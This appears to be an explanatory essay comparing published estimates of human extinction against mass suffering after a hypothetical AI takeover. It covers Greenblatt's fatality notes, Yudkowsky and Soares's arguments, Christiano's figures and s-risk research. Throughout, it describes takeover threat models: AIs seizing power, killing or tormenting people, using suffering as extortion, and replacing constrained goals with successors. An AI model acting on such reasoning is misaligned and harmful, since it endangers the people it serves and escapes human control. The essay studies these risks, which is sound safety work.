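# How likely is mass suffering, compared with extinction, after an AI takeover? The published estimates

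## What is being compared, and the routes to suffering

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power in the world. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have mostly treated it as a way for humanity to go extinct. A smaller group of researchers think extinction might not be the worst result. Several of them work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. After a takeover, AI systems could keep people alive in misery. They could also create new minds that suffer, far outnumbering the people alive today. Very few authors have estimated how likely any of these outcomes is, and their estimates are hard to interpret without knowing what each author meant by takeover, death and suffering.

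### What a takeover could do to people

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, gives one of the more exact definitions in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He counts an event as a takeover when misaligned AIs (systems that go badly against what their developer intended, and that no other group of humans controls) seize effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilization. The definition excludes cases where the AIs got their power by trading with humans and mostly kept their side of the deals. It also excludes a dictator who conquers the world with obedient AI systems. A cruel dictator is a common example of how mass suffering might come about, so an estimate of mass suffering given an AI takeover leaves out a scenario that an estimate covering all causes includes.

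Three broad things could then happen to humans. Extinction means that no human survives. Neglect means that some or all people survive but hold no power, under AI systems that do not aim to harm them. Their lives could still be harsh. Greenblatt, for example, allows for an AI that boils the oceans during its industrial expansion while keeping people alive in a shelter. A torment-level outcome means that many beings undergo severe, inescapable suffering that is worse for them than death.

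The categories of death and suffering overlap in Greenblatt's estimates. He counts as dead anyone whom the AI alters without informed consent in a way that the person would consider as bad as death or worse. He also counts people whose brains the AI scans and copies into a computer if, on reflection, they would object to this or to what happens to them afterwards. His death toll would therefore include people whom an AI uploaded against their will and then kept in endless misery, although "torment" is the more natural word. In a separate footnote, he grants that living people could meet other fates as bad as death or worse, which he leaves out of the toll. He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

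### Suffering on a cosmic scale

Researchers who specialise in this subject more often talk about s-risks, short for suffering risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gives the usual definition, which is risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means relative to the expected future suffering that Earth-originating life may have some control over. Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017), a talk for the same organisation, instead sets an absolute threshold of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

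These thresholds can give different answers. On the relative definition, someone who already expects a grim future needs a bigger disaster before it counts as significant, so two people could agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether to call it an s-risk. The relative threshold can also be low. Althaus and Gloor's Center on Long-Term Risk paper gives the example of an event that creates $10^{25}$ unhappy beings in a future that already holds $10^{35}$ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They class it as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for outcomes that wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

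All of this differs from the torment of living humans. Daniel separates the scope of a risk (how many beings it reaches) from its severity (how bad it is for each of them). Lifelong torture with no chance of escape is worse for the victim than a fatal car crash, but if there is only one victim, its scope is as small as possible. He gives an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator called Matt breaks the will of Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, by making her live through months of solitary confinement in what is only a few seconds for him. This is dreadful for Greta, but it isn't an s-risk because she is the only victim.

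The torment of every living person would probably not be an s-risk if it lasted only for their natural lives. Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond what exists now, so it excludes factory farming, which by 2020 killed about 70 billion land animals a year. There are roughly eight billion humans. Their torment might be more intense than anything animals suffer in battery cages, but it would be hard for the total to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude unless the AI also prolonged their lives enormously or made copies of them.

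An s-risk can also involve no humans. The victims might be digital minds (minds that run on a computer), which an AI could create long after it had killed everyone. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) therefore lists uncontrolled AI as both an existential risk and an s-risk, but an empty universe as only an existential risk. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds can suffer. Baumann notes that several popular theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory and integrated information theory, allow artificial sentience in principle (though on integrated information theory the hardware matters, and its leading proponents doubt that ordinary computers would qualify). Anyone certain that machines cannot feel can dismiss much of what s-risk researchers worry about.

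### How the suffering could come about

Many of the proposed routes are instrumental, meaning that an AI causes or allows suffering because doing so helps it reach some other goal. Daniel uses the standard example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It could cause suffering without malice, because it needs a labour force and its worker programs might learn the way animals do, with something like pain steering them away from mistakes. Baumann makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding or penalising what it does. The evolution of pain suggests that penalties make learning more efficient, and a complex enough learner might feel them.

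In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni adds that suffering from this source is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design capable minds that suffer little or not at all. If designing them is hard, an indifferent AI may have no reason to make the effort.

The paperclip maker might also want to run simulations. It could simulate humans to predict what they would do in a conflict, or aliens who might one day interfere with its factories. If the simulation were detailed enough, the simulated people might be conscious, and Bostrom coined the word *mindcrime* for the harm a superintelligent AI could do in this way merely by thinking. DiGiovanni describes a civilization that simulates the evolution of life on other planets to learn what kinds of rivals might exist. Removing the pain would take effort and make the simulation less accurate, so the simulators might leave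 it in, through generation after generation of simulated animals. Experiments on real captives could also cause suffering as a side effect of gathering information, as animal testing does.

Threats could also lead to mass suffering. If two powerful AIs compete for the same resources and only one cares about conscious beings, the indifferent one can threaten to create vast suffering unless its rival gives way. Althaus and Gloor's Center on Long-Term Risk paper already mentions this kind of extortion. Nobody suffers if the rival gives in, but if it refuses, the other AI may carry out its threat, perhaps because it bound itself in advance in order to be believed. DiGiovanni notes that every party then ends up worse off, and that this can happen even if no AI involved wants harm for its own sake. Similarly, Matt in the *Black Mirror* story didn't enjoy Greta's suffering but used it to make her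 obey.

On a value-driven route, by contrast, an AI (or whoever directs it) wants the suffering, either for its own sake or as punishment, out of cruelty, spite or a desire for retribution. An AI might acquire such motives if its training favoured a preference for harming others, or if it learned to imitate vengeful people from human data. In the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk make spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models a main focus of their empirical work, but concede that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

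In a near miss, developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values, so that it cares about minds but gets something essential wrong. A training error might reverse its concern, so that it tries to increase the suffering it should have reduced. Or it might have a mistaken idea of happiness and fill the world with minds in a wretched state that it takes for bliss. In the second case the AI doesn't see that state as suffering, but the route is still value-driven because the state is its goal, not a means to something else.

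Baumann sorts s-risks by whether anybody intends the harm. Incidental s-risks are side effects, caused by agents who are indifferent to the suffering or who would prefer a painless method but won't make the sacrifices it requires. Agential s-risks come from agents who cause harm on purpose. Natural s-risks occur without any powerful agent. His example is wild animals suffering on a great many planets. His categories mostly match the division by motive.

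| Route | Why the suffering happens | Motive | Baumann's class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker minds, simulations, experiments | By-product of useful work | Instrumental | Incidental |
| A threat carried out | To make a rival yield | Instrumental | Agential |
| Cruelty, spite, retribution | The agent wants it | Value-driven | Agential |
| Near miss | The AI aims at a state that is in fact suffering | Value-driven | Agential (DiGiovanni's placing) |
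| Wild animals on many planets | Nobody brings it about | None | Natural |

The agential and instrumental categories overlap when an AI carries out a threat. The harm is agential because the AI causes it deliberately, and instrumental because the AI does so to win a concession. Baumann classes threats in an escalating conflict as agential, although his description of that class, an agent who "actively and intentionally wants to cause harm", fits a sadist better than an extortionist. A reader who finds sadistic AI implausible therefore can't rule out agential s-risks on that ground alone.

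The opposite combination, value-driven and incidental, is ruled out by definition, but one of Baumann's examples comes close. He classifies violent simulations made for entertainment as incidental, which is right if the audience would enjoy unfeeling characters just as much, but if it wouldn't, the simulations are cruelty. Natural s-risks are mostly irrelevant to the comparison with extinction after a takeover, since wild animals on distant planets would suffer whether or not an AI had seized power on Earth.

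### Conditional and unconditional figures

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, such as suffering given takeover. An unconditional probability doesn't assume that any other event has happened. Published estimates in this field include both kinds, which are easy to mix up.

The following numbers are invented, and nobody holds them. Suppose a takeover is 20% likely. Suppose that, given a takeover, human extinction is 25% likely and the torment of surviving humans 1% likely, which leaves 74% for neglect. Multiplying by the chance of a takeover gives the unconditional figures:

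- extinction: 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%
- torment: 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Extinction comes out 25 times as likely as torment. The ratio was already 25 to 1 before the multiplication, because the 20% cancels, so two people who disagree wildly about the chance of a takeover can still agree about the ratio. Things go wrong when someone takes one figure of each kind. Setting the unconditional 5% for extinction against the conditional 1% for torment gives 5 to 1. Setting the conditional 25% against the unconditional 0.2% gives 125 to 1. (An unconditional figure may also cover causes that have nothing to do with a takeover, such as a pandemic on the extinction side or the human dictator on the suffering side, and then no multiplication will recover it.)

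Now count digital minds as well. Let $d$ be the probability, given a takeover, that the AI runs digital minds in torment on a vast scale, and assume for simplicity that $d$ is the same whatever happens to the humans. The probability of torment for somebody, human or digital, is then $0.01 + 0.99d$. With more invented values:

| $d$ | Torment of humans or digital minds, given takeover | Same, unconditional | Extinction to torment |
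| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% | 0.2% | 25 to 1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 12.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 30% | 30.7% | 6.1% | 0.8 to 1 |

Extinction and torment are equally likely when $d$ is about 24%. Nothing about the fate of humans has changed between the rows.

$d$ is the chance that such minds can suffer at all, multiplied by the chance that an AI would run them in torment if they can. Estimates of 50% and 20% give the 10% row. Lowering the first estimate to 25% gives $d$ = 5% and a ratio of about 4 to 1.

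Counting digital minds also means that extinction and torment can both happen in the same takeover. In the 10% row, 2.5% of takeovers end with every human dead and digital minds in torment, and those cases appear on both sides of the ratio. Subtracting them from the 25% chance of extinction leaves a 22.5% chance that a takeover ends in extinction without mass digital suffering.

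## The view that takeover means extinction and almost never suffering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) with present methods, it will kill everyone. They make this claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They treat torment, by comparison, as a rare special case.

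### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

The argument begins with the AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make an AI kind. They also think that developers can't choose an AI's goals precisely, because they grow these systems through training and don't design them part by part. Very few of the goals that training might produce have anything to do with people.

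Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) considers an AI wholly indifferent to humans and other living things. Such an AI could burn plants and animals, including people, as fuel. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. That is little energy for an AI that can build solar collectors all the way round the Sun, but it could do both. It would burn the biosphere as long as it got more energy out than it put in, because a slightly earlier start would let its space probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. Even if it didn't burn the biosphere, enclosing the Sun would leave the Earth to freeze.

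People are also a danger to the AI because they might build another superintelligence. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart for materials than to watch them forever.

On this view, the AI wouldn't keep people for their usefulness either. Soares points to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and which remain because some people like them. Humans still keep cows because they can't yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something they would rather have. A sufficiently capable AI could rearrange human atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment.

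Soares wrote this to explain why people would die, but the same reasoning counts against torment. Prisoners take up energy, space and guarding whether they are in pain or content. An AI that has no use for human labour or company would seem to have no use for human pain either, so only an AI with some particular interest in people would torment them.

### A smaller target than extinction

Yudkowsky had compared the two outcomes directly some years earlier in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (last updated in 2017). He wrote the entry for Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He defined a hyperexistential risk as any advanced AI whose outcome is "worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips".

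A hyperexistential risk differs slightly from an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor's future with one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones contains an s-risk, but it isn't hyperexistential because most people would presumably prefer it to a universe of paperclips. A universe of paperclips that also contains one person in endless pain is hyperexistential, although Daniel wouldn't count a single victim as an s-risk.

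Yudkowsky thinks extinction is more likely than mass suffering but gives no probability. He writes that most simple goals would have an AI rearrange the universe in a way that "merely kills us", whereas "a hyperexistential catastrophe is a much smaller target". His example of such a catastrophe is Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer that hates humanity keeps the last few people alive to torture them. To cause something like that, an AI has to want, or at least single out, particular states of the world that are extremely bad for people. He is not certain of the ranking, and when he calls such catastrophes narrow special cases, he adds in brackets "or at least it seems this way and we sure hope so".

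*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book against a critical blogger. It points out that Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die, which is different from claiming that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. The book's title therefore doesn't give a probability of extinction, so readers can't subtract one from 100% and divide the remainder between neglect and torment.

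There are surely more possible goals that ignore people than goals that involve hurting them. But developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for responses that humans like, so the resulting goals might concern people much more often than goals drawn at random from all the possible ones. Goals that involve hurting people could be likely, even though they are a small share of the possible goals, if they are similar to the ones developers intend.

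### How alignment work could bring torment closer

Yudkowsky does think that a careless attempt at alignment could raise the risk of suffering, and his Arbital entry is mainly about how to avoid this. Suppose developers write an exact description of human values, $V$, into an AI that tries to make $V$ as large as possible. If an error flips the sign, the AI maximises $-V$ instead, using that description to look for the worst possible world by human standards. In a badly built system, a cosmic ray that changes a single bit could be enough to flip the sign. A paperclip maker with its sign flipped would try to have as few paperclips as possible, so it would have no reason to torture anyone.

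The description of $V$ also helps an extortionist. If an AI cares about $V$ and gives in to threats, the most effective threat is to create the world where $V$ is lowest, so a rival has a reason to prepare to create it.

An apparent remedy is to add a decoy to the AI's goal, making it $U = V + W$, where $W$ attaches an enormous penalty to something harmless that nobody would otherwise make, such as a piece of paper bearing a particular meaningless string of characters. An AI trying to minimize $U$ would then cover the universe in paper, as long as printed sheets lower $U$ more than suffering people do for the same amount of matter. An extortionist would also threaten to print sheets instead.

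Yudkowsky thinks this decoy fails because the AI would undo it. The only reason to print the sheets is that the AI minds them, so an AI that wants as few of them as possible does best to build a successor that doesn't mind them. He considers fixing this by penalising some event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, with a weight low enough that the AI doesn't devote all its effort to preventing it.

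Yudkowsky's preferred solution is an early AI that carries out limited tasks and never receives a full account of human values. It avoids large effects on the world except those its operators allow. The people labelling its training examples use the same label, "bad", for death and everything worse. A simple error then can't steer the AI towards torment, because the AI can't tell torment from death, though Yudkowsky concedes that subtler errors might. One reader objected in the comments that such an AI would be indifferent between extinction and something worse, and would refuse to let a dying patient die even if the patient begged for death. Another doubted that anyone can teach a machine what people value without also teaching it what they dread, because people mostly value one thing relative to another.

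Yudkowsky thinks torment is much less likely than extinction, but he would still change an AI's design to prevent it. He wants developers to avoid "even very tiny probabilities" of torment, because the stakes are so high and he thinks they can stay far from it. He doesn't ask them to stay equally far from extinction, because he thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits.

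Leading companies now do nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky recommended. They train language models on enormous collections of human text, including descriptions of torture, and then try to instil good values. The models therefore contain the information he wanted to keep out. But a model can know what people dread without having a goal defined by it, so this training doesn't by itself put current systems one sign error away from catastrophe.

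Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt that developers will come close enough to aligning an AI for this to matter. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they imagine an AI with every human value except a taste for novelty, which repeats the same "best" day forever. They find this implausible because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost surely be skilled enough to stop the AI from acting before they had finished. If the same holds for near misses that end in torment, present-day developers are unlikely to cause one because they lack the skill to come that close. The risk would rise if alignment methods improved a good deal without becoming reliable, or if developers got nearly everything right by luck.

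### What indifference leaves out

An AI that doesn't care whether humans live also doesn't care whether its own workers suffer. Yudkowsky's definition uses a universe full of paperclips as the dividing line between outcomes as bad as extinction and worse ones, which makes sense if nobody suffers in making the paperclips. But if the systems that run the mines and factories are digital minds in pain, that universe could be a fate worse than death, even though the AI's goal has nothing to do with suffering.

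An AI would need an unusual goal to torment humans for its own sake. But if capable minds that don't suffer are hard to design, which is the condition DiGiovanni set, almost any goal could lead it to run digital workers that suffer. Digital suffering would then be likely for the same reason that human extinction is. Soares's essay doesn't discuss how hard such minds are to design.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have painless machines in mind. One of the AIs they imagine in the supplement spends much of its resources "unconsciously" pursuing a strange form of curiosity. The comparison with horses also gives their view some support, because an AI that can rebuild matter as it likes needn't put up with the drawbacks of animal minds. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they deny caring only about humans, describe their values as broadly cosmopolitan and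 say they don't expect AIs to fulfil them. Their case for expecting little suffering among humans is nevertheless much more developed than their case for expecting little among machines.

### How much depends on the AI not caring at all

Soares grants that his essay shows only what an indifferent AI would do, and that concluding everyone will probably die also requires the claim that an AI is unlikely to care about people at all. He believes this claim because he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

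Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, disputed this in a comment on Soares's essay. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable while it expanded would delay it by closer to a month than a year. With so little at stake for the AI, he argued, even a faint preference about whether people live or die would outweigh the value of their atoms. He added that humanity would spend a trillionth of its own resources, about $100 a year, on many things, including respect for gods that hardly anyone believes in. He put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer 50% than 99%. Greenblatt also thinks that slight concern could keep many people alive. Another commenter answered Soares's point about guarding humans, arguing that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy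 compared with the person's own body.

If an AI needs almost no resources to keep people alive, the case against torment is weaker too. Keeping them alive in pain would also take almost no resources, so a faint wish to hurt them would be enough. Torment would then be rare only to the extent that the wish is rare.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that picks up a little of every preference it encounters in training, and so devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to giving free people what they want. They doubt that AIs will acquire preferences this way. If one did, they expect its other preferences to distort the result. It might grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite and vengefulness along with their better desires, and fill their world "with pain and cruelty". Or it might copy human brains into a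 computer and leave them alone, so that the first people to master the environment rule it as dictators until the stars burn out.

They call these examples, not predictions, and they still mainly expect that an AI won't care in the first place. They mention in a footnote that the hopeful version assumes a bias towards things people speak well of. Without that bias, the AI would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. A Hell the size of a billionth of the universe could hold far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

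So the ratio of extinction to torment depends heavily on how often AIs care about people at all. Let $c$ be the chance, given a takeover, that the AI has some concern with humans, kind or cruel, and let $s$ be the chance that this concern takes a form that torments them. Assume for simplicity that an AI without any such concern always kills everyone and never torments anyone, and that an AI with some concern never kills everyone. Extinction then has probability $1 - c$ and torment has probability $cs$. With an invented value of 2% for $s$, and two invented values for $c$:

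- If $c$ is 1%, extinction is 99% likely and torment 0.02% likely, a ratio of 4,950 to 1.
- If $c$ is 50%, extinction is 50% likely and torment 1% likely, a ratio of 50 to 1.

The ratio falls about a hundredfold even though caring AIs are no crueller than before. Someone can agree with Soares that torment is a tiny fraction of the possible forms of caring and still reject his ranking, or at least others' confidence in it, because they think some form of caring is common.

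Soares himself, replying to Christiano, called it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He doesn't think this would save anyone, because he expects the AI to prefer an improved imitation. People who protect nature might still change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals, and an AI that liked humans might likewise replace them with a version it liked better. He counts this as killing everyone, but there would still be minds afterwards, and he doesn't settle whether their lives would be good or terrible.

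Soares's confidence also depends on how a takeover unfolds. Christiano thinks humans are most likely to die because AIs are fighting each other and being slow or generous would put them at a disadvantage. He also mentions weak AIs that carry out threats to make humans back down, and AIs that simply don't like humans very much. He considers each of these more likely than death from pure indifference, and threats and dislike can cause suffering as well as death. Soares suspects that a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, which would leave less time for threats.

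He is less certain about the details than the title of the later book might suggest. He told Christiano that he wasn't arguing with high confidence that humanity would have no small future, such as on an asteroid turned into a computer or in a zoo run by aliens who had bought copies of people's brains. He had barely tried to work out how likely these fates were compared with oblivion, because he thought the question mattered little next to losing the rest of the universe.

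## The view that many humans survive, with suffering left unestimated

Soares saw little point in estimating how often people would survive a takeover in some small corner of the universe. A few forecasters have tried, and most expect many people to survive. They classify takeovers by how many people die, but none estimates how often the survivors suffer.

### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

Greenblatt guesses that, given a takeover, human extinction is about 25% likely and about 50% of the people now alive die in expectation. The 50% figure is an average over the ways a takeover could go, weighted by likelihood, not a prediction that any particular takeover would kill half of humanity. He adds up three causes of death.

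| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | What else he estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| An AI's wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The middle column adds up to 24%. The 5% applies only if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. Treating the three causes as independent gives about 22%, but the estimates are too rough for the difference to matter. In the remaining 75% of takeovers, he thinks about 35% of people die on average. That adds about 25 percentage points, bringing expected deaths to about 50% of people.

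He describes the notes, which Redwood Research published on its blog, as "pretty low-effort", and was sorry that the forum LessWrong featured them instead of something better. He also doubts that the probability of extinction given takeover should change what anybody does. Whether it is 10% or 90%, humanity would lose control of its future, and he thinks that loss is bad enough to settle most practical questions.

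### Why slight concern might be enough

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, but they disagree about how strong a reason an AI would need to keep people alive.

He expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If they kept people only as uploads (scanned brains running on a computer), the loss might be nearer a trillionth. In the comments he explained that the AIs could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then carry on. Almost all the loss comes from that pause. Giving humanity a whole star a few decades later would be a far smaller loss than the delay,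 at least for a patient AI.

He puts the chance that AIs have at least this small motivation at about 85%, and the chance that a small motivation fails anyway at about 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, which he rounds to 70%. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. He adds a little for AIs that don't want to expand fast. This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.

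A small motivation to save people could fail if the AI is so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it values. Several AIs might also be in an industrial race, in which any AI that stopped to save people would lose a large share of its resources. Or the AI might never act on the motivation. Greenblatt points out that human organisations almost never do a good job of their smallest and cheapest priorities.

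The AI's motivation to keep people alive could come from its own preferences or from others who offer it something in return. Those others might be aliens it meets later, or agents it never meets. Decision theorists call trade with agents it never meets acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at about 75%, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If those conditions held and the two sources were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84%, close to his original 85%. But the conditions might not hold, and he agreed with a commenter that the sources are correlated, so the combined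 chance should be lower.

He had become less optimistic by then. In the LessWrong discussion of the Redwood Research notes, he raised the chance that expansion alone kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, from 25% to about 35%. He also raised the chance of something effectively like extinction from 15% to about 25%, and attributed much of that change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction. No revised total was found, but putting the new 25% into his original calculation gives roughly a one in three chance of extinction given takeover.

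Several commenters thought he was still far too hopeful. One objected that valuing something slightly doesn't mean spending a small share of your budget on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy, and an AI that had a better use for that galaxy would take it.

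Greenblatt replied that he meant caring enough to give up a tiny share of one's wealth, however large that wealth is. He said even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this was a feature of human minds that a superintelligence would be especially unlikely to share. Another commenter complained that Greenblatt was generalising from one example, since humans are the only advanced minds anyone has observed.

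The estimate depends largely on how this disagreement is resolved. One commenter accepted Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at 10–15% at most. If that figure replaced Greenblatt's 85%, industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly nine takeovers out of ten. Nobody in the discussion had direct evidence about how a superintelligence would value a distant galaxy against eight billion people.

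Some readers worry more about the takeover itself than about the industrial expansion. A weak AI might kill people to stop them from launching missiles or building a competitor. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the history of coups that a takeover might not cause mass death, since coups usually kill a small share of the population and often go better for the plotters when they are bloodless. His critics answered that an AI, unlike coup leaders, doesn't need people to rule over. He conceded that mass death becomes more likely if many rogue AIs are active at once, because only one of them has to benefit from it.

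### Where torment falls in Greenblatt's categories

Greenblatt's 4% for an AI that actively wants to kill people is the part of his estimate closest to torment. He suggests that such a motive could be left over from training, where humans are highly salient, so the AI might end up with a strange, unintended preference about them. He considers this unlikely because he thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now. If it did happen, he says, it could lead to "somewhat net negative universes", though probably much less bad ones than a universe optimised for suffering.

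Greenblatt also mentions threats. He finds it unclear why anyone would care about harming a powerless group of humans, but one possible reason is to pressure someone who cares about them. The AI could make the threat itself, or another system could pay it to carry one out. He says this "would likely result in worse than death outcomes". He gives no probability for it, and one is hard to derive from his numbers.

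He defines death to include people uploaded against their will and then mistreated, people whose brains the AI rewires so that they highly approve of it, and people whose wishes it changes so drastically that they become someone else. His 8% chance that an AI's active motives cause many deaths therefore covers people in agony, rewired people who might feel wonderful, and people who are simply dead. It excludes other fates as bad as death, and he doesn't consider simulated humans whom the AI creates later and who don't descend from anyone now living. So torment could be more or less likely than 8% without contradicting anything he wrote.

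Greenblatt's critics came closer to the question of suffering when they asked what else an AI with tiny motivations might do. One commenter asked why an AI that acts on a faint wish to preserve people wouldn't also act on a faint wish to remake the Earth so that everyone obeys the law, or so that a personal assistant always has rewarding work. Greenblatt replied that he hadn't ignored such motives, and that an AI could keep people alive with few resources while doing something else that destroyed the Earth. Another commenter imagined that aliens who traded for humanity might want a pleasant zoo, or frozen copies to study. A third suspected that many people, especially religious ones, would rather die than spend eternity as an upload in such a zoo.

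Greenblatt said it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to treat people in a way that was as bad as killing them, or nearly so. That is a reason to expect torment to be rarer than survival in decent conditions, because those who want people harmed would have to outbid those who want them to live well. This argument is weaker for extortion, because the more others care about humans, the more useful it is to threaten to harm them.

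### Christiano's list

In 2023 Paul Christiano published a list of his own probabilities because people kept asking him for the chance of "a really bad outcome from AI" and meaning different things by it. His definition of takeover is looser than Greenblatt's. He means a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care a lot about helping people, and he says it might not even be an objectively terrible future. His figures are unconditional:

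- AI takeover: 22%, made up of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for the smarter systems that those AIs build in turn.
- Most humans die because of an AI takeover: 11%.
- Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 46%.

Dividing 11% by 22% suggests that about half of all takeovers kill most people. One reader noticed that the 11% covers only the first ten years after powerful AI arrives while the 22% has no time limit, which would make the true share higher. But Christiano thinks nearly all the takeover risk falls within those ten years, so half is a fair reading. It also matches his remark to Soares about the chance that a takeover kills billions. By "most" he meant more than 50% of people, and he said the probability that most people die was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expects to die.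 He gives no separate figure for a takeover that kills everyone.

The 46% is broader, and includes the 22% for takeover and 9% for extinction from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The remaining 15% covers other ways of ruining the future during rapid technological change, such as people driving themselves crazy, making unwise commitments or "creating a permanent dystopia". He mentions dystopia only in this category, which excludes takeover and covers other outcomes too, so the 15% is not an estimate of mass suffering after a takeover.

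Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might give 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on another, without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

Readers asked Christiano about suffering, which he had not estimated. One asked whether he considered s-risk relevant and, if so, what probability he gave it. Another asked how the dystopias without mass death were distributed, since there is "an enormous difference between 1984 and maximally efficient torture". A third question was about the probability that people survive but cannot kill themselves, which would make a dystopia inescapable. Christiano answered several other questions, including one about the chance of takeover if nobody made any policy effort to avoid it (about 50%), but no reply from him to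 the three about suffering was found.

In reply to a different comment, he wrote that, like Greenblatt, he thinks human survival depends mainly on AI systems caring a small amount about people. He hadn't thought deeply about it because a world where AIs don't care very much about humans "seems pretty bad for humans in expectation". This is a judgment about the average, which could be bad because many people die, many live badly, or a few suffer terribly.

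Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, and that he shares fears about AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement. His 2023 breakdown of takeover outcomes is the most recent one found, and it dates from when AI systems were far less capable.

### Levin's split between few deaths and nearly everyone

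John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, responded to Greenblatt in 2026 with a different distribution. He expects a takeover attempt either to kill relatively few people or to end in extinction. His overall estimates, which don't assume that a takeover has happened, are:

- 29% for a superintelligence that either kills everyone or spares only a very small share of people, whom it keeps powerless in a kind of zoo
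- 8% for one whose death toll lies somewhere between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for one that kills less than 1%

He says this comes to about 89% expected fatalities given takeover. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number fits if the first two groups are the takeovers, with everyone dying in the first and half of humanity on average in the second, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89%. On that reading, 29 of every 37 takeovers, or 78%, end in extinction or a zoo.

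Levin doubts that people would remain passive while the oceans boiled. He thinks they would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He thinks most people would die and the rest survive only if the AI cared just enough to spare some people but too little to spare the others. He also argues that societies protect their members well until their defences break. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until patients overwhelm them, and an army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. He compares the result to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

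Some of this is compatible with Greenblatt's numbers. An average death toll of 50% could come from a mixture of bloodless takeovers and exterminations, without any takeover killing half of humanity. Levin's objection to the shelter is stronger. Greenblatt's AI rounds people up once it has secure control, but Levin thinks people would resist before then unless the AI's control were total and almost instantaneous. The airliner comparison is weaker because an AI that wanted some people alive could choose how many to spare, whereas nobody chooses how many people survive a crash.

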